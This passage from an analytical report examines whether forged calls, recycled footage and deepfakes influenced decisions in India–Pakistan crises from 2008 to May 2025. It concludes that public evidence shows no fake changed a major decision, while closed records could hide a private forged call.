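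Most of the false material was recycled footage and photographs. Indian users shared a clip from the video game *Arma 2* as film of the Balakot strike, and photographs of people killed in the 2005 Kashmir earthquake as pictures of dead militants. On the Pakistani side, old photographs of crashed Indian aircraft circulated as pictures of wreckage from the new fighting.

India had already bombed Balakot when people passed off a game clip as film of the raid, so this footage could not have prompted the strike. Pakistan's leaders did not need a video to know that Indian jets had bombed their territory. No published account attributes a military decision by either government to false footage. Pakistan's military spokesman did wrongly announce the capture of two Indian pilots before correcting the number to one, but that error came from the confusion of battle, not forgery.

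Williams and Drew (2020), in *Escalation by Tweet*, examined how social media affects such crises. Their project at King's College London held a workshop of experts and practitioners in May 2019 and ran two simulations, the first with three groups of master's students. They argue that escalation now resembles a complex web more than a ladder, so a crisis need not escalate one step at a time. CSIS's *Mean Tweets*, which summarizes a presentation of the project's early findings, reports that most tweets are "cheap talk" that readers interpret through beliefs they already hold, but that social media can still contribute to escalation under certain conditions by affecting how leaders make decisions.

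These findings are about social media generally, but they fit what happened in 2019. An Indian who already thought the raid had succeeded would take the game clip as confirmation, while the governments were reacting to real air strikes. But simulations with students are weak evidence of how generals behave, and the first one was partly a trial run for the second. Williams and Drew also recommend that officials adopt a "no tweeting policy" during crises, which might have stopped Asif from tweeting but would not have prevented the call to Zardari.

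### The call, the tweet and the game clip

| | Zardari call, 2008 | AWD News story, 2016 | Balakot footage, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it reach a decision-maker? | Yes, the president | Partly: a defence minister with limited military authority | No evidence |
| Did that person believe it? | Yes | Apparently | No evidence |
| Was it still uncorrected? | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| Did it change a decision? | Probably, the air force alert | Yes, but only a decision to tweet | No sign of it |
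| What limited the harm? | Rice's phone call to Mukherjee | Israel's denial and restraint | The governments had better information |

The forged 2008 call, which reached an official privately through a channel his staff trusted, had more effect than the forgeries posted in public. Governments and journalists can check a public fake, and the person it misquotes can see it and object. Mukherjee could not deny the call until somebody told him about it. The alleged fake order of May 2025 would resemble the 2008 call more than that month's public deepfakes, but the allegation is uncorroborated.

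Three cases support only a limited conclusion. The 2008 call came during a terrorist attack and the 2016 story during a quiet week, so the crisis may have mattered as much as the channel. Governments also have good reason to hide private hoaxes that fooled them, so there may be other cases, including harmless ones.

A public channel can also be a trusted one. Axios' *Tweeting our way to a nuclear war* (2020) notes that *Escalation by Tweet* came out the same day hackers took over several prominent Twitter accounts. If hackers posted a threat from a minister's real account, it would look authentic until the minister regained control of the account or denied the threat elsewhere.

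A voice clone would make the 2008 hoax easier to repeat. The Indian official told the Americans that the real Mukherjee had never spoken to Zardari by telephone and had last met him that May. Zardari may therefore not have known his voice well enough to notice an impostor, but today a caller with a voice clone could also fool someone who did. Zardari's staff skipped a check that would have exposed the hoax, which was to ring the Indian ministry back on a number they already had. The same check would expose a cloned voice.

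## Did synthetic media change any decision in May 2025?

No published evidence shows that synthetic media changed a military or diplomatic decision in May 2025. The reasons officials gave, and those researchers have since reconstructed, concern real killings, drones, missiles and telephone calls. But both governments' records are closed, so a leader could have acted on a fake without the public knowing.

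One way to narrow the possibilities is to apply the four tests (reach, belief, no correction and a changed decision) to the fakes circulating at the time of each major move.

### India's strikes of 7 May

India struck because of the attack at Pahalgam, where gunmen killed tourists while the government was presenting Kashmir as returning to normal. According to Clary's account for the Stimson Center, hardly anyone doubted after Uri and Pulwama that India would respond, and the debate over the next two weeks was about the form and scale of the response.

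Clary reads the choice of targets as a political signal. Two of them, Muridke and Bahawalpur, are in Punjab, Pakistan's heartland province, and have long-standing links to anti-Indian militant groups, but most observers had thought them too sensitive for India to hit. Domestic politics also played a part. Thirteen of the 30 people McClafferty interviewed pointed to India's upcoming local elections, which gave its leaders a reason to look decisive.

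Nothing suggests that India would have held back without the fakes that circulated before its strikes. These included AI-generated pictures of the dead and the clip in which Donald Trump seemed to promise to "erase Pakistan". The Trump clip was more likely to matter, since a government planning strikes wants to know what Washington will tolerate. But Indian ministers could ask Washington directly, and X users had attached a correction to the clip within a day, about five days before the strikes. The pictures may have added to public anger, but the attack really had killed 26 people, and India had suspended the Indus Waters Treaty the day after it.

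### The drone exchanges

The fighting could have stopped on 7 May. India had hit its targets and Pakistan had apparently shot down Indian jets, so each could claim to have made its point. Clary infers that Pakistan's leaders thought the shootdowns were not enough to deter India in future.

India says that Pakistani drones attacked that night, which Pakistan denies. On the morning of 8 May India sent its own drones against Pakistani air-defence radars and described this as a reply in the "same domain, with the same intensity". The next night followed the same pattern, with India attacking four more air-defence sites. India's air force also had a narrower reason to attack radars, because it had probably just lost several aircraft and each radar it destroyed made later raids safer for its pilots.

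The forged Chaudhry admission appeared on 8 May, during these exchanges. It could hardly have deceived Pakistan's commanders, who knew how many JF-17s they had. Indian commanders could have believed it, but India continued the attacks on radars it had begun that morning. No Indian official is known to have cited the clip.

Pakistan's denial of the drone attack, which made India's strikes of 8 May look unprovoked, probably mattered more than the clip. In a genuine statement, Chaudhry said that India had "lost the plot". According to Clary, some members of Pakistan's elite complained in private that day that their government should have hit back the night before. If India's account of the drones is right, Pakistan's false denial helped create this pressure to retaliate. Clary does not say that the complaints changed what the government did.

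### The last night

Air Marshal A. K. Bharti, India's director general of air operations, explained the strikes on Pakistani air bases at a press conference on 11 May. He said that after "relentless attacks" by Pakistani drones, India's leaders had decided to send a message by striking "where it would hurt". A former Indian officer told McClafferty that the choice of Nur Khan air base, close to Pakistan's nuclear command, showed that India could reach anywhere in the country.

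Indian leaders had also heard a real threat from Chaudhry on the evening of 9 May, at about the time Vance was phoning Modi. Chaudhry rejected calls for restraint and said that India should "take a hit" for the damage it had done, and that Pakistan would answer at a time of its own choosing. This gave India more cause for alarm than the deepfake, which showed him appealing for peace.

His statement also suggests that Pakistan intended to retaliate before India struck the air bases. According to McClafferty, Pakistan launched its operation of 10 May to restore deterrence without escalating disproportionately. One fake then in circulation showed Pakistan's prime minister conceding defeat, but he knew it was false. A fake might still have made Pakistanis demand revenge, but they already had reason to be angry because Indian drones had reached Lahore and Karachi, the country's two largest cities.

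The order of events that night is hard to establish. India said that high-speed missiles began arriving at its air bases after 1:40 am Indian time, while McClafferty's chronology has India launching its own strikes at 1:40 am. At about 2:15 am, Pakistan's military spokesman made the unsupported claim that India had fired six missiles that landed on Indian soil. Clary thinks that by then neither side could have been sure whose turn it was to strike. Pakistan may have made the claim as a pretext for firing ballistic missiles, Clary suggests, or because it misread signs of the Indian attack that was coming. A misreading would be the closest thing to a false alarm in the public record, but nobody has traced it to a fake.

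### The ceasefire

Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, spoke to Pakistan's army chief, General Asim Munir, early on 10 May, Pakistani time, and offered American help in starting talks with India. Pakistan values such help because India has insisted since 1972 on settling their disputes without outsiders. Clary concludes that this offer, American pressure and the night's violence persuaded Pakistan to stop, and that India judged further strikes not worthwhile. Indian media reported another reason for Pakistan's decision, saying that Indian intelligence had intercepted Pakistani messages showing fear of attacks on Pakistan's command systems.

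These conversations took place before Pakistan could properly assess what its missiles had hit, so its leaders may have overestimated their success when they agreed to stop. If so, a false belief helped to end the fighting. That belief would have come from incomplete military reports, which are enough to explain it without synthetic media. McClafferty finds no evidence that either government's public story of victory was decisive in ending the crisis.

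Fakes might also have made India doubt a genuine offer. India's DGMO did not answer Pakistan's first call, at 9:15 am, and Clary suspects that Delhi was still deciding what to say. Shishir Gupta, an Indian journalist close to Modi's government, reported that India then ignored calls from Pakistan's foreign minister and its traditional allies. According to Gupta, the Indian foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, told Rubio that any offer must come through the military hotline. A forger would have found that line hard to use, but India's long-standing objection to mediators is enough to explain the demand, and nobody has said that India was worried about deepfakes.

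A fake apology attributed to Jaishankar was also circulating that day. Pakistan's government had little reason to take it seriously, because Rubio was passing messages to and from Jaishankar himself.

The clearest case of information changing a decision was in Washington. Vance dismissed the war as none of America's business, but unpublished intelligence led him to telephone Modi a day later. The explanations offered in the press and by Clary all involve real military activity. Nobody has suggested that the intelligence was fabricated, but outsiders cannot check it.

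### Decisions came faster than corrections

On the last night and the next day, the two governments often acted within an hour or two of each other. The table uses the times in the Stimson Center and BASIC accounts, converted to Indian time.

| First event | Next event | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Vance telephones Modi, 9:30 pm on 9 May | India intercepts a suspected Pakistani missile near Sirsa, soon after midnight | About 2½ hours |
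| Pakistan says India has fired six missiles, 2:15 am | India strikes Nur Khan, 2:30 or 3:00 am | 15–45 minutes |
| Reuters reports a meeting of Pakistan's nuclear command authority, 8:00 am | Pakistan's DGMO first rings India, 9:15 am | 1¼ hours |
| The two DGMOs speak, 1:15 pm | They agree to a ceasefire, 3:30 pm | 2¼ hours |

Public corrections were much slower. BOOM took at least 13 hours to fully debunk the Chaudhry clip, and the second night of drone attacks began and ended in that time.

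A fake could therefore easily keep misleading the public through several military moves. Leaders had other sources. An air force can find out whether it has lost two jets without a fact-checker, and a foreign minister knows whether he has apologised. The delay in fact-checking would matter more for a fake about the enemy's plans, which a government cannot check against its own records.

Short deadlines also make things harder for forgers. To influence a decision due in 45 minutes, a forger must make a convincing fake and get it to the right person within that time. A forger could prepare a clip in advance, but would then have to guess what the leaders would be deciding.

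Clary thinks the Pakistani military's announcement of a nuclear command meeting, which the defence minister soon denied, may have prompted the crucial call between Rubio and Munir, though the timing is too uncertain to be sure. If he is right, the announcement had more effect than all the deepfakes and shows how quickly a message from a trusted source can work.

### Television, ministers and the rumour of a radiation leak

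False material reached people in government, but most of it was not synthetic. Kiren Rijiju, India's parliamentary affairs minister, posted a picture of an old naval drill as if it showed an attack on Karachi. He had no command over the navy, which knew it had not attacked.

The strongest case involving AI is Ishaq Dar, Pakistan's foreign minister, citing the forged *Daily Telegraph* page that praised Pakistan's air force. Rubio discussed the ceasefire with Dar, among other officials, so a synthetic image certainly reached a senior figure. Dar may have believed it, although politicians sometimes quote things they doubt. But he cited it after the ceasefire, and it led only to an embarrassing correction. Khawaja Asif's reply to the fake Israeli threat in 2016 ended similarly.

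Indian television channels falsely reported that Pakistani cities had fallen and that there had been a coup in Pakistan. South Asian Voices also lists a report that India had struck a Pakistani nuclear base, while Pakistani state media claimed that India's S-400 air-defence system had been destroyed. The Indian government knew where its own troops were, so stories of captured cities could not mislead it. The coup story was more dangerous in principle, because radar and satellites cannot show who controls an army. But Rubio was negotiating with Munir as army chief by the night of 9 May, and there is no sign that Delhi acted as though anyone else was in charge.

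The false reports led to one recorded government decision. India's home ministry issued an advisory on broadcasting, warning that dramatic coverage could make citizens indifferent to real alarms and hamper emergency services. The advisory was meant to calm the situation.

The Karachi port story is one of the non-synthetic cases. Gupta reported that Pakistan raised its fear of an imminent attack on the port in a brief hotline conversation at 10:38 am on 10 May. A day and a half earlier, millions of people had seen false claims that the port was already in ruins. Pakistan had a real reason to worry apart from those claims, because Indian ships were manoeuvring in the western Indian Ocean and India's navy later said it had prepared to strike Karachi. The call is also missing from the timeline that Indian officials gave to parliament, and Clary allows that Gupta may have got it wrong.

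The most alarming rumour was that India had bombed an alleged nuclear weapons store in the Kirana Hills and caused a radiation leak. It seemed somewhat plausible because India had hit the nearby Sargodha airbase and damaged its runway. The evidence was false posts about radiation and unclear footage of a strike in hilly country, some of it from another war. India's air force denied attacking the site.

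If the rumour had been true, India might have broken a 1988 agreement in which the two countries promised not to attack each other's declared nuclear facilities. Three of McClafferty's interviewees said that the agreement had held throughout the crisis. Pakistan's military could inspect its own hills, so the rumour was unlikely to frighten the people who controlled the weapons. It could more easily have frightened foreign governments. But Vance made his call before the strikes that led to the rumour, so the rumour cannot have prompted the call. It is unknown whether the rumour affected American diplomacy on the morning of 10 May, and Clary does not say when it first appeared.

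### What researchers have claimed

The best-known warning came from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which publishes an annual survey of the world's nuclear forces. In its press release *Nuclear risks grow as new arms race looms* (2025), issued five weeks after the ceasefire, the researcher Matt Korda said that strikes on nuclear-related sites, combined with "third-party disinformation", had "risked turning a conventional conflict into a nuclear crisis".

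Korda gave no example and did not say who the third parties were. They could be television channels, anonymous users or a foreign government. Korda inferred a risk from two conditions, one of which, the strikes, was real. The statement does not show that disinformation influenced anyone.

The claim became stronger when newspapers repeated it. ThePrint's *Strikes on nuclear infra, disinfo nearly sparked nuclear crisis* (2025) quotes Korda accurately, but its headline changes "risked" to "nearly sparked". A false report can slightly raise a very small risk without bringing a nuclear crisis close. A year later, SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) stated that India had attacked bases that probably had nuclear roles, but that "both sides took steps to avoid escalation". Its passage on the conflict does not mention disinformation.

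In SIPRI's fuller treatment, *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk*, Wan (2026) writes that AI-enabled disinformation "could easily have spiralled" into a longer conflict and possibly direct nuclear confrontation. Wan cites as evidence the false victories shown on television in both countries and General Chauhan's remark that Indian forces spent 15 per cent of their time countering fake news. Neither shows that a leader believed a false report. Wan also warns that future efforts might "more successfully" obscure the battlefield, which implies that the 2025 efforts did not fully succeed.

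Chauhan's figure is still the best evidence that false material affected military work at all. Taken literally, it would amount to about 13 hours of an 88-hour conflict. Nobody has published how the military arrived at it or how much of the false material was synthetic. Chauhan did not say that time spent on denials had delayed anything more urgent, though it could have.

Khan and colleagues at the Center for the Study of Organized Hate argue that falsehoods fed the escalation. Their study is good evidence of what circulated, who posted it and how many views it drew, but it contains no testimony from the people who ordered the strikes, so its claim about escalation is an inference. It is reasonable to infer that the falsehoods affected public opinion. But India's government accepted a ceasefire while many of its citizens believed that Karachi was burning, so any pressure the falsehoods created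 was not strong enough to keep India fighting.

Clary is more cautious. In his reconstruction of the crisis, he calls the level of misinformation extraordinary but treats it mainly as an obstacle to finding out what happened. He explains every major decision without citing a fake, and concludes that both sides calibrated their moves even when they surprised each other. The Stimson Center's *Christopher Clary* (2026) is a video interview with him for the crisis's first anniversary. Its description focuses on lessons from the Iran conflict and future competition between India and Pakistan. It does not mention false material, though the interview itself may.

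McClafferty's study for BASIC deserves the most weight on how the two sides saw the danger, because she interviewed former officers and diplomats from both. She judges that neither side had a strong incentive to use nuclear weapons first, though Indian and Pakistani interviewees disagreed about how weak that incentive was. Both sides thought they could control escalation and fight a limited war safely. Strategists call this the stability-instability paradox, in which the fear of nuclear war prevents a total war but makes smaller ones seem less risky. On this account, India and Pakistan escalated as far as they did because they felt confident, and did not need a fake to frighten them into it.

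Eight of McClafferty's interviewees said the volume of contradictory reports made it hard to tell which sources were reliable. She mentions the deepfakes of leaders apologising and conceding defeat, and calls false information a "potential" accelerant of inadvertent escalation, but does not report that any fake had that effect. Her interviewees had left office or had never held it, and may not have seen what serving commanders saw. Former officers also have some reason to say their own side was in control.

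Their confidence is a risk because a leader who feels in control may be slower to question a report that fits the plan. McClafferty warns that shorter decision times and mutual misreading are making crises harder to control.

In *A Live-Streamed Crisis*, a companion article for BASIC, Neog describes following the fighting from India as director of a research institute. A former Indian DGMO told Neog that "only about 30% of a war is actually fought on the battlefield" and that the rest is optics. Well-informed colleagues fell silent because they feared spreading something false, and Neog relied on official Indian briefings while watching what Pakistan's establishment put out. During a blackout in Jammu, close to the border, messages in WhatsApp groups told people to hoard food and fuel, although neither was running short.

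Neog argues that governments used to control most information in a crisis and now compete with anyone who has a phone. Officials must follow procedures before they can declare a video fake, so viral clips spread faster than official corrections. This could make it harder for governments to interpret each other's signals. But Neog found that India's fact-checking had improved since 2019 and saw no evidence that the state had lost control of information. Neog documents effects on residents and analysts but only infers a risk for governments.

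Such confusion may matter more in a later crisis. In *One Year After Pahalgam*, Pervaiz (2026) compares the Indian and Pakistani accounts of the fighting and asks how their differences could shape the next crisis.

### What the closed records could hide

Nineteen months after the ceasefire, neither India nor Pakistan has opened its records of who saw what before each decision. How much we can infer from the lack of evidence depends on how likely evidence was to come out. Suppose there was initially a 10 per cent chance that a fake had changed a major decision. If such a case had a 50 per cent chance of becoming public by now, the lack of evidence lowers the probability to about 5 per cent. If it had only a 10 per cent chance, the probability falls to about 9 per cent. The starting figure is invented, but the comparison shows why a lack of evidence means little when governments keep secrets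 well.

Secrets do leak in both countries. Dawn reported the 2008 hoax call within a week, and the Wall Street Journal's account of the intelligence that alarmed Washington appeared in August 2025, less than three months after the fighting. But a government that had been deceived would be embarrassed to admit it, and the governments in Delhi and Islamabad both present May 2025 as a success.

Clary could not establish whether the Iranian and Saudi foreign ministers carried important messages between the capitals, what exactly had worried Washington, or how Pakistan's commanders understood the strike on Nur Khan. A false report could have affected any of these without leaving a public trace.

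A public video that influenced a government's decision would probably have left traces, such as an official statement quoting it or a hurried denial, and fact-checkers and journalists have searched that material thoroughly. A forged call or voice message to one person would leave almost nothing for them to find. Any undiscovered case from May 2025 is therefore more likely to be a forged call or message to a minister's office or an army headquarters than a video on X.
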